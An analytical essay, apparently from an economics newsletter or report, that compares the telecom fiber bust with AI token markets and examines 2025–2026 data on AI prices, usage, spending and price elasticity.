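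### The telecom boom and bust

Communications companies made that kind of mistake in the late 1990s. Their customers' usage grew rapidly before, during and after the crash, but many of the companies went bankrupt.

The best-known justification for the boom was the claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, which is 12.5-fold growth a year. The claim came from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran the largest internet backbone, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998.

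Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim against network operators' published data. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was taking off, but was only doubling every year by 1997. Odlyzko later estimated that it kept doubling every year through 2002.

A company that planned two years ahead on WorldCom's figure, that traffic doubled every hundred days, would have built about 40 times too much capacity. Traffic grew about 32-fold from 1997 to 2002, but at WorldCom's rate it would have grown about 300,000-fold.

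Wavelength-division multiplexing made the surplus of fiber capacity worse. A strand of optical fiber had carried one laser signal, but this technique let engineers send many signals down the same strand at once, each in a slightly different color of light. A system that the equipment maker Ciena introduced in 1996 carried 16 colors, and later ones carried 80 or more. An owner could multiply a cable's capacity by changing the equipment at its ends and along the route, without laying new cable. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?*, a newsletter essay that compares the fiber boom with AI, puts the gain in capacity at between ten and a hundred times. The technology arrived just as companies were laying half a trillion dollars' worth of new fiber, much of it with borrowed money.

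If a route got five times as many strands and each strand carried 50 times as much, its capacity would be 250 times as large, and traffic that had grown 32-fold would fill about an eighth of it.

Estimates at the time commonly put the share of long-distance fiber in use at a tenth or less. That figure overstates the waste, because digging accounts for most of the cost of a fiber route and it made sense to put plenty of spare strands in each trench. But the companies were competing for traffic, and their spare capacity cost almost nothing to use, so prices collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history, after its accountants had concealed billions of dollars in costs. Divergent Compute puts the loss in the industry's stock market value at more than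 $2 trillion.

One price tracked over the whole period is transit, the monthly fee for carrying traffic to and from the rest of the internet. William Norton, who advised network operators, recorded typical US prices per megabit per second of $1,200 in 1998, $200 in 2002, $5 in 2010 and $0.63 in 2015. The table compares these prices with traffic growth, using Odlyzko's estimates up to 2010 and Masanet and Lei's worldwide growth rate after that. The last column gives the elasticity if lower prices caused all the growth in traffic, so it is an upper limit.

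| | Fall in price | Growth in traffic | Spending, if all traffic paid for transit | Highest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 6-fold | 16-fold | 2.7 times as high | 1.5 |
| 2002–2010 | 40-fold | 26- to 43-fold | 0.6 to 1.1 times as high | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 2010–2015 | 8-fold | 4-fold | half as high | 0.7 |

The calculation is crude because it mixes US and worldwide figures, and because companies such as Google and Netflix moved much of their traffic in the 2010s to private connections that bypassed transit. But the shift is large, and it resembles what happened to lighting. Traffic growth slowed from 100% a year to 50–60% in the 2000s and about a third in the 2010s, although prices kept falling steeply. One likely reason is that video came to dominate traffic, and people have limited time to watch it.

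The first row also complicates the usual story about the crash. Demand for bandwidth from 1998 to 2002 may well have been elastic, and spending at transit prices would have nearly tripled. The companies failed because they had built and borrowed for far more than that, which shows that elastic demand doesn't protect a supplier whose capacity grows even faster.

The companies that carried internet traffic didn't earn more after 2002 either. Between 2002 and 2015, traffic grew roughly a hundredfold or more, while its total value at transit prices fell by about half. Much of the money went instead to the companies that connected homes and to those that sold advertising, films and software over the network. If AI followed this course, cheap tokens could be very good for companies that build products on them and bad for those that produce them.

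Divergent Compute proposes to test whether AI is heading the same way by asking if revenue grows more than tenfold when the price falls tenfold. That test is much too strict, because usage would have to grow more than a hundredfold, which requires an elasticity above 2. To avoid the fate of the fiber companies, AI companies need enough revenue to cover what they spent on capacity, which depends on how much they built as well as on how demand responds to lower prices.

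### Fiber lasts for decades and chips do not

A fiber cable can work for 25 years or longer. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years, and also test the effect of a four-year life. They note industry reports of one to three years in some deployments, but also clear evidence of servers running for more than five years. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so an old chip may stop being worth the electricity it uses before it breaks.

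This makes a surplus of chips more costly for society than a surplus of fiber. Unlit fiber from the 1990s was still usable when online video and cloud computing increased demand, and whoever had bought it out of bankruptcy could light it cheaply. A chip that sits idle for five years loses most of its value, although its building and power connection remain useful.

A surplus of chips should also end sooner, but not as soon as the five-year figure implies. If a company had doubled its purchases every year and then stopped buying, about half of its chips would be less than a year old when it stopped. It would retire only 23% of them in the first three years and the other 77% in the next two. That is long enough to bankrupt a company with large debts, though much shorter than the decade or more that spare fiber held prices down.

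Better software is AI's counterpart to multiplexing because it gets more tokens out of every chip already in the data center, whereas better chips add capacity only when someone buys them. Once each strand of fiber could carry a hundred times as much data, fiber owners had no reason to light more strands. Similarly, an AI provider will have spare chips if its software improves faster than its customers' usage grows.

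## What has happened to AI prices, usage and spending so far?

Data on AI prices, usage and spending cover only about three years. Until late 2025, the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly the same while the models got much better. In 2026 the average price fell steeply. By late summer, American businesses were using more tokens every month but spending hardly any more on them.

### 2023 to 2025: better models at a steady price

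GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, cost $30 per million input tokens at launch. By late 2025, the price of the best AI capability of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, according to Demirer and colleagues, who used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. A fall that large would take GPT-4's price to 3 cents per million input tokens.

Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. As the price of a given level of capability fell, customers moved to newer models that cost about as much as the old ones once had. Few used the best models available, and even customers with fairly demanding work mostly used models well below that level. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but consistently handled less than 30% of tokens.

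When the average price is steady, spending grows as fast as token use, and both grew very fast. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software, can see what its customers pay for AI. In Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rises 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month. On OpenRouter, weekly token use grew about 19-fold in roughly a year, to just under 6 trillion, according to a16z's *Jevons or Bust*. (a16z is a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.)

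Google reported a far larger count, which rose from 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025 to 980 trillion in July and 1.3 quadrillion in October. It doubled in about three months, then grew by a third in the next three. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that October that developers were buying 7 billion tokens a minute directly. That comes to about 300 trillion a month, less than a quarter of the total. Much of the rest went into free products such as the AI summaries in Google's search results, so the total is weak evidence of what customers will pay for.

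Growth also paused several times in 2025. Token use on OpenRouter was flat in April, June, August and September, though a16z notes that it jumped to new highs after each pause. The share of American businesses on Ramp that paid for AI fell in June and again in September, to 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?*. It rose to 44.8% a month later, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and reached 56.8% in October 2026.

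### The average price falls

Silicon Data, a company that tracks AI markets, publishes an index of the average price per token, weighted by how much customers use each model. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that the index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 and had fallen 54%, to just under $1, by October 22. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, had by then fallen 48% from its late February peak of $1.22. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in the November 11 update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), that Ramp's index fell 21% over the latest month.

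OpenRouter's average price for paid tokens fell even more, by 83% between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

Silicon Data's index doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, but by October it had fallen roughly back to its late-2025 level.

These indexes are more reliable for the direction of prices than for their level. In September, Ramp's average price for Anthropic's tokens was about 90 cents per million, while a rival index from the company Ornn put it above $1.70. This nearly twofold gap probably reflects different mixes of customers, models and cached tokens. Ornn's figure then fell to 83 cents, according to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

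### Why it fell

In late July, OpenAI cut the list prices of two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, by up to 80%, and Anthropic announced price cuts in August. According to Anthropic's IPO prospectus, customers also pay 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Some of that saving may come from using fewer tokens rather than from a lower price per token.

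Some customers moved to open-weight models, and Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, told Phillips that this partly explained the decline. However, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that only 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that spend on AI use the platforms that offer open-weight models, and some of those businesses use the platforms to reach closed models. Open-weight models may have mattered more as competition for closed ones. OpenAI made its July cuts three days after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3, though the timing doesn't prove that the release caused the cuts.

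Many more companies switched to cheaper models from the same suppliers, often by changing a default setting. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a software company with more than 10,000 staff whose coding tool starts with Claude Sonnet, so developers who prefer the more expensive Opus have to select it every time. On Ramp, frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, still higher than at the start of July. Customers did not reliably move to a more expensive model even when it was much better. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company in the first month after its release.

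Cached tokens also lowered the average price. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that agents work through long interactions in which much of the input is cached. Longer jobs can therefore raise token use while lowering the average price. Suppose a customer pays GPT-6 Sol's rates of $2 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. Using a million of each costs $2.20, an average of $1.10 per million. If longer agent jobs raise cached input to 4 million tokens and leave fresh input unchanged, the bill rises to $2.80 but the average falls to $0.56 per million.

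| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 times as many |
| Average price per million | $1.10 | $0.56 | down 49% |
| Spending | $2.20 | $2.80 | up 27% |

Token use has soared and the average price has halved, as in the real data, but no price was cut, so the customer wasn't responding to a lower one. Some of the growth in tokens and some of the fall in average price therefore reflect the same change.

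Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is equal to 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price of Anthropic's tokens on Ramp fell 22% between August 1 and early September. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the cuts came partway through the quarter and Anthropic's revenue includes subscriptions. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the fall in the average price came from cheaper models and caching rather than list-price cuts.

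### More tokens for the same money

OpenRouter's paid token use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, and customers' spending on those tokens grew 7.6-fold. Most of the increase in spending came early in the year, when token use and spending grew at closer rates than they did later. The table compares the whole period with the latest months. The price change in the second row and the token growth in the third are calculated from the other two figures in each row.

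| | Tokens | Average price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January 5 to November 16 | 44 times as many | down 83% | 7.6 times as high |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks against the previous four | up 39% | down 28% | unchanged |
| Ramp, latest month | up nearly 30% | down 21% | up about 2% |

EconoTimes also reports that OpenRouter's token use rose 79% from October to November, while the average price fell 39%. Spending would then have risen about 9%, so "unchanged" may slightly understate its growth.

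OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, free models, traffic from resellers and customers who bring their own accounts with a model's developer. Its users have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about low prices than most customers do. Some of its growth also comes from customers who were already buying tokens elsewhere. According to 许, Goldman Sachs used OpenRouter's data and another source to estimate in September that token demand had risen about 18-fold since December and that demand for frontier models had grown half as fast.

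Ramp's panel of more than 85,000 American businesses shows the same pattern in a different group of buyers. Token spending was flat in August and September while usage kept rising, which Kharazian told Phillips had not happened before. In October, total AI spending rose 1.65% to a new high. Token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These rates are far below the 2025 average of 24% a month.

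Ramp first suggested that spending growth slowed in August because many engineers were on vacation. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) calculates that a summer lull would have to be about two and a half times the size of the December one to account for Anthropic's slower growth. October is stronger evidence against Ramp's explanation, because spending still barely grew after the engineers had returned. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices.

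Late transactions keep changing Ramp's monthly spending figures. For the 1% of firms that spend the most per employee, which account for about 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic, Ramp first estimated median July spending at $7,400 per employee. A month later it raised that estimate to about $8,000, and by November to $9,873. The revisions total a third of the original estimate, far more than the 9.7% drop in August that made headlines. In the later data, spending still fell in August, by 13%, then partly recovered in September and reached a new high of about $10,200 in October.

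The pauses of 2025 are an imperfect precedent for the current pause in spending growth. In those pauses, token use or the number of paying businesses stopped growing for about a month and then picked up again. In the fall of 2026 both are still growing, and a pickup in usage alone may not be enough to restart spending growth. If prices keep falling 21% a month, customers have to use 27% more tokens each month, or 17 times as many after a year, to keep spending level. Prices are unlikely to fall that fast for long, and spending could recover simply because they steady.

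### Anthropic's revenue

A company's own revenue includes the customers that the panels miss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the quarterly figures from Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on November 2. The first-quarter figure below is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
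| Revenue (billions) | $4.7 | $11.6 | $17.0 |
| Increase on the previous quarter (billions) | | $6.8 | $5.4 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, which does not look like saturation in the ordinary sense. But its revenue grew by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second. The $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts would explain about two fifths of that difference, or less if the cuts also increased usage.

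Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to competition, saying that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's were impressive. He also mentioned claims of a seasonal dip and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Competition may well explain part of Anthropic's result, but it can't explain why spending on Ramp stalled, since Ramp's token figures also cover OpenAI.

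Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have picked up. Its run-rate revenue, which projects a recent short period over a full year, was $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July. It reached about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The third-quarter total implies a rate of about $70 billion in September, so revenue grew by roughly 15% in October alone. This assumes that Anthropic calculates run rate and reported revenue in similar ways. Anthropic also warned in the filing that growth may slow, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

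In the same month, businesses on Ramp increased their token spending with Anthropic by 0.5%. The difference is too large to be noise in the run rate, and the growth most likely came from customers outside Ramp's data. Ramp's panel leans toward startups and technology companies, which adopted AI early and may have been the first to economize. It leaves out consumers, foreign companies and any large company that pays its suppliers through another system. Businesses can also buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. They then pay the cloud company, so Ramp may not record the purchase as spending on Anthropic.

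The stall in Ramp's data is therefore real for the early adopters in its panel, but it doesn't show how the whole market is doing. Anthropic's revenue doesn't either, because a company can grow by taking business from rivals.

### Slok's two conclusions

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, drew opposite conclusions from this record within four months. In June 2026 he called corporate AI spending "Jevons paradox in action" and argued that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) supports this with Silicon Data's index of the average price per token, which had doubled since late 2025, but presents the doubling as an increase in spending. Customers were paying more for each token, which is close to the opposite of what the Jevons paradox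 requires.

Rogelberg also cites better evidence from consultants at Bain, who found that token costs halved during 2025 while token use rose 450%. If "token costs" means the average price paid, spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. But models also improved a lot that year, so companies would have used more tokens even if prices hadn't fallen.

By October, Slok had seen the flat months in Ramp's data. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* suggests that demand for compute "may exist only when compute is effectively free". 许 reports that Slok also described the demand curve for compute as flat and highly sensitive to price, because businesses cut back or switch to cheap open-weight models when prices move even slightly. If total demand were that sensitive, falling prices would have raised spending sharply. Switching between models makes demand for each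 seller's models look price-sensitive, but it is little evidence of how sensitive total demand is.

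## How strongly does AI usage respond to price?

Published estimates of the price elasticity of AI usage range from about 0.5 to nearly 7, largely because they measure different things. The more careful studies measure how sales of one product or one seller respond to its own price, and most of their estimates are close to 1. The elasticity of the whole market matters more for filling data centers. It is probably lower than these estimates over weeks or months and could be higher over several years, but the studies so far cover too short a period to show whether it is.

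### Why it is hard to measure

Better models cost more and also sell more. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per million tokens and sells 100 billion tokens a day, while a much better one costs $5 and sells 200 billion. Customers are paying for quality, and might buy far more of the better model if it cost $1, but an analyst who looked only at prices and sales would conclude that they prefer to pay more.

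It is hard to solve this problem by following one model as its price changes, because most models keep their launch price. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models on OpenRouter, weighted by usage, changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. In a New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found that changes in models' own prices accounted for 0.02% of the price variation in six months of OpenRouter data, and differences between models accounted for the rest.

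Usage also grows for reasons other than price, as it did in 2025, when the average price hardly moved. And sales influence prices as well as the other way round, because a company may cut the price of a model that is selling badly or avoid discounts when its servers are full.

### Sellers of the same model

OpenRouter's customers can often buy the same open-weight model from several providers at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to hold quality constant. They collected 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day, and fitted an equation of this form:

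log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + effects of speed, latency and context length + fixed effects

Latency is the wait for the first token, and context length is the longest request a provider accepts. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each date, model or provider, which removes whatever the observations in that group have in common. The estimate of ε depends on which fixed effects the equation includes.

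| Fixed effects | ε | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Each date and each model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each provider of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

With only a constant for each date, the equation compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and sell more, which hides about half of the response to price. Adding a constant for each model raises the estimate to 1.08. A cheap provider might still attract customers for another reason, such as reliability. The last version removes lasting differences between providers, so the estimate depends on how usage changes when one provider's price changes relative to other providers' prices for the same model.

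The standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data don't show whether a price cut would raise or lower a provider's revenue.

An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for providers of an identical model, since customers could save money by switching to the cheapest provider. Even some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a provider partly by price unless the customer names one. Customers either care a lot about differences between providers that the equation leaves out or don't follow prices closely from day to day.

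### From one seller to the whole market

A provider that cuts its price gains sales partly by taking them from rivals. If every provider cuts its price, the gains from rivals cancel out. The market elasticity is therefore a single provider's elasticity minus the percentage of sales that provider loses when all its rivals cut their prices by 1%.

Suppose ten providers each sell 100 million tokens a day and one of them cuts its price by 10%. If demand for its tokens has an elasticity of 1.1, it sells about 11 million more a day. If 8 million of those come from rivals, only 3 million are new usage. If all ten cut their prices by 10%, each gains 11 million from its own cut and loses 8 million to the others. Total usage rises by 3%, so the market elasticity is 0.3.

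The split between 8 and 3 is invented, and Demirer and colleagues do not estimate the real split. But they expect the market elasticity to be substantially smaller than their estimate for one seller, so they see little scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run.

Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, cites their estimate in an argument about the whole industry's revenue, but the estimate applies to individual sellers, not the whole market. If the market elasticity were 0.3, a tenfold price cut would only double token use, and the industry would lose 80% of its revenue.

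The constant for each model and date makes the comparison between sellers credible, but it also absorbs any change in the model's total use. If all providers of a model cut their prices and its total use doubles, the method can't attribute the increase to the lower prices, so it can't estimate the market elasticity.

Demirer and colleagues' data on new models offer some indirect evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash that month, total token use grew and other popular models lost little usage. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, so low prices may have attracted new usage. Some of the growth could also have come from developers who had been buying AI elsewhere.

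### Groups of models

Lisk worked around the lack of price changes by grouping 53 models into 20 products, each made up of one company's flagship, balanced or value models. A product's average price varies much more than a single model's price, but it also changes when customers switch between models within the product, even if no list price changes.

To separate the effect of price on usage from the effect of usage on price, Lisk predicted each product's price from the number and quality of competing models, then estimated how usage responded to the predicted price. This works only if competing models have no connection with demand for the product except through its price. That may not be true, because companies could be launching the most models where they expect demand to grow fastest.

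Lisk also had to assume a size for the whole market, including tokens that customers buy elsewhere or decide not to buy. Lisk's preferred assumption is twice OpenRouter's usage. The last column of the table is calculated from Lisk's estimates by multiplying the price coefficient by the assumed share of the market outside OpenRouter.

| Assumed market, as a multiple of OpenRouter's usage | ε for an average product | Implied ε if all OpenRouter prices fell together |
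|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Model breaks down | |

With a multiple of 3, the model implies that customers buy more when prices rise. The other estimates for an average product fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether demand for such a product is elastic.

The implied figures in the last column are low because of the form of the equation, so they are not evidence that total usage hardly responds to price. Lisk set the size of the market at a fixed multiple of OpenRouter's usage in every week. OpenRouter's share of the market therefore never changes, and the data can't show what makes total usage rise or fall.

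Lisk's finding about switching is more robust to small changes in the preferred assumption. When one product's price changes, usage of other products in the same category (open-weight or closed) responds about 15 times as strongly as usage of products in the other category. A price war among open-weight models would thus mostly move customers between them. The finding also means that Demirer and colleagues' estimate, which covers only open-weight models, may not apply to closed ones.

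### OpenAI's discounts in summer 2026

The closest thing to a price experiment was a half-price discount on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14, 2026. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total discounts to 60% and 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price and serves as a comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily token use during the discount period with the 19 days before it. The spending figures and elasticities below are calculated from the reported changes in token use and the total discounts.

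| | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount from July 30 | 60% | 90% | None |
| Daily tokens | 5.6 times as many | 13.8 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| Spending | 2.2 times as high | 1.4 times as high | 1.1 times as high |
| ε, if the discount caused the whole increase | 1.9 | 1.1 | |

Luna's token use rose the most, but its price also fell the most, so spending on it grew less than spending on Terra.

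These elasticities include the effect of customers switching from other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Competing companies' share fell by 5.3 percentage points, about three quarters of that gain, and other OpenAI models' share fell by 1.9 points. Competitors' token counts still rose slightly, so some of the discounted tokens may have been new usage. Estimating how many would require knowing how fast competitors would have grown without the discounts.

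More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. About 32% used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them at least as much as before. These figures include customers who had already used the models at full price, so the share of new customers who stayed was probably lower.

Yet daily token use of the two models was 38% higher after the discount than during it, even though the end of the discount doubled the price of both, assuming OpenAI's list-price cuts stayed in place. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

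More likely, a few large customers or the normal growth of a new model outweighed the effect of the price over such a short period. Either could also have inflated the increases during the discount. All three models had launched on July 9, less than three weeks before the discount began, and many customers may still have been trying them out. Sol's small increase suggests that the models' newness had only a modest effect, but Sol may appeal to different customers.

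A 19-day discount is also a poor guide to the effect of a permanent price cut. Customers may bring forward work they would have done later, which exaggerates the response. But few companies would redesign a product around such a short discount, so it may also miss some of the demand that a permanent cut would create.

### The ratios people quote

OpenRouter publishes its own measure of price elasticity for paid usage. EconoTimes reports that it fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to November 16. The readings are consistent with this formula:

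measure = log(new tokens ÷ old tokens) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

For example, paid token use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%. The formula gives log(1.79) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.61), or 1.2, which matches the fourth-quarter reading. Dividing 79% by 39% would instead give 2.0.

This ratio is the price elasticity only if falling prices caused all the growth in usage. On the constant-elasticity curve, Q = A·p^(−ε), it works out as:

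measure = ε + log(new A ÷ old A) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

The second term becomes very large, whatever the value of ε, if A (the part of demand that doesn't depend on price) grows while the price barely falls. The average price was roughly flat in 2025, so the ratio for that year would have been very large or meaningless.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. In all three quarters, ε is 0.5 and causes other than price double demand.

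| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 13% | 47% | 63% |
| Growth in tokens caused by price | 1.07-fold | 1.37-fold | 1.64-fold |
| Growth from other causes | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Total growth in tokens | 2.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Measure | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The measure drops just as OpenRouter's did, even though customers respond to price the same way as before. OpenRouter's decline could therefore reflect faster price cuts, slower growth from other causes, weaker price sensitivity, or some mix of these.

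Causes other than price had a large effect on AI usage in 2026. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents' share of tokens on the platform rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. In October, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request. Agents became more capable over the year, so some of the growth in their usage would probably have happened even if prices had stayed the same.

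Changes in usage also lower the average price directly. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% to 73% in just under a year. Closed models cost roughly eight times as much per token, judging by the two groups' shares of tokens and spending. At that gap, the shift would halve the average price even if no company cut its prices. The average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 in early January to $0.12 in November for agents, but only from $0.82 to $0.41 for human users. Agents' heavy use of cached input probably explains part of the difference.

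Tunguz (2026) states in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that a 1% price drop leads to 4.3% more tokens on Ramp and 6.8% more on OpenRouter. These are ratios of the same kind, and they don't fully match the figures they are based on.

For Ramp, Tunguz reports that token use grew 11.1-fold, spending grew 4.7-fold and the average price fell 43%. A 43% price fall gives an elasticity of 4.3, but the growth in tokens and spending implies a 58% fall, which gives 2.8. The price and spending series may cover different sets of tokens. For OpenRouter, tokens grew 50-fold and spending grew 21-fold, which also implies a 58% price fall and gives an elasticity of 4.5. An elasticity of 6.8 would require a price fall of only 44%.

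OpenRouter itself reports much slower growth in spending. From early January to late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending on them grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84%. The ratio of token growth to price decline, both measured in logs, is 2.2.

| Data | Growth in tokens | Growth in spending | Implied fall in price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, from Tunguz | 11.1-fold | 4.7-fold | 58% | 2.8 |
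| OpenRouter, from Tunguz | 50-fold | 21-fold | 58% | 4.5 |
| OpenRouter's own figures | 52-fold | 8.4-fold | 84% | 2.2 |

None of these ratios is a good estimate of price elasticity, because all of them treat the rise of agents as a response to price.

Tunguz also infers an elasticity well above 1 from Anthropic's results. After Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025, the company's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132%. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and Anthropic could have won some of those sales from competitors, so the increase is weak evidence of how total AI usage responds to price.

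Kedrosky (2026) makes the opposite error in *Chart of the Day*, writing that OpenRouter's data show the elasticity falling "ever closer to zero". Growth in spending had fallen close to zero, but the elasticity was 1.2. If the elasticity were zero, customers would use the same number of tokens at any price, so the latest four-week price fall of 28% would have cut spending by 28% instead of leaving it level.

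A ratio of 1.2 doesn't show that demand is still elastic, though, because if other causes also increased usage, the true response to price within the period was weaker. From October to November, 10% extra demand from other causes would have been enough to put the elasticity slightly below 1. Agents were spreading fast, so short-run demand on OpenRouter was probably inelastic by then.

### Short run and long run

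Demirer and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run because companies may take time to decide whether to use AI and for how much of their work. A company may not respond to a small price change this week but may start a new project after a large fall over a year. They consider the enormous growth in token use consistent with this delayed response.

Budgets are one reason for the delay. Dubach imagines a bank that has approved $2 million for AI contract review when its supplier cuts prices tenfold. The bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million. A fixed budget produces an elasticity of exactly 1, but only until the bank sets its next budget. It might then spend more because contract review has become such good value, or less because it has no more contracts worth reviewing.

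Slow adjustment can make elastic demand look inelastic for a long time. Suppose the eventual elasticity is 1.2 and customers make 25% of the remaining adjustment every three months after a price cut. The measured elasticity is 0.3 after three months and 0.8 after a year, and it doesn't pass 1 for more than a year and a half. Long before then, AI prices have usually changed again and much better models have come out.

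The effect of price is also harder to isolate over longer periods. AI agents needed both cheap tokens and better models, so an estimate of elasticity will be too high if it attributes all of their usage to lower prices and too low if it attributes none.

### What a good estimate would need

A good estimate would need price changes that are unrelated to demand. A company such as OpenRouter could give randomly chosen customers 30% off every model and charge the rest full price. Because the discount would cover every model, it would give customers no new reason to switch models. Better models and new kinds of agents would affect both groups, so their effects would cancel out in the comparison.

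Customers could still move work from other suppliers to the discounted account, so researchers would need records of each customer's total AI spending, including subscriptions and purchases through cloud companies. They would also need to record cached input, fresh input and output separately, so that a change in the mix of tokens didn't look like a change in price.

The discount should last at least two years, so that customers have time to set new budgets and redesign their products. Researchers would also have to split the largest customers evenly between the groups before assigning discounts. Otherwise, several could land in one group by chance and change the result, much as a few very large customers changed the totals after the GPT-5.6 discounts.

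Even this experiment would miss some effects of a general price fall. If AI became cheaper for everyone, software companies might build products that are not worth building for a small group of customers with a discount. Exchange rates could help measure this wider response. AI companies mostly set token prices in dollars, so when a country's currency falls, AI models become more expensive for all buyers there at once, with no change in quality. But currencies often fall when an economy is in trouble, so researchers would have to separate the effect of higher AI prices from the effect of lower incomes.

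## Can consumer demand run out?

Even if AI were free, demand for text that people read themselves would have a limit. The world has about 8 billion people, each with 24 hours in a day and a limited reading speed.

### The reading-speed ceiling

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who has led teams at Google and Baidu, works out the speed in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*. A person reads around 250 words a minute, which is about 6 tokens a second. If everyone in the world read AI text for an hour a day, a twenty-fourth of them would be reading at an average moment:

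8 billion people × 6 tokens a second ÷ 24 = 2 billion tokens a second

Most chatbot questions are short requests. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for such requests. A tenth of that would have been enough for everyone in the world to read AI text for an hour a day. Reading it for all 16 waking hours would require 32 billion tokens a second. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have passed that level by mid-2026.

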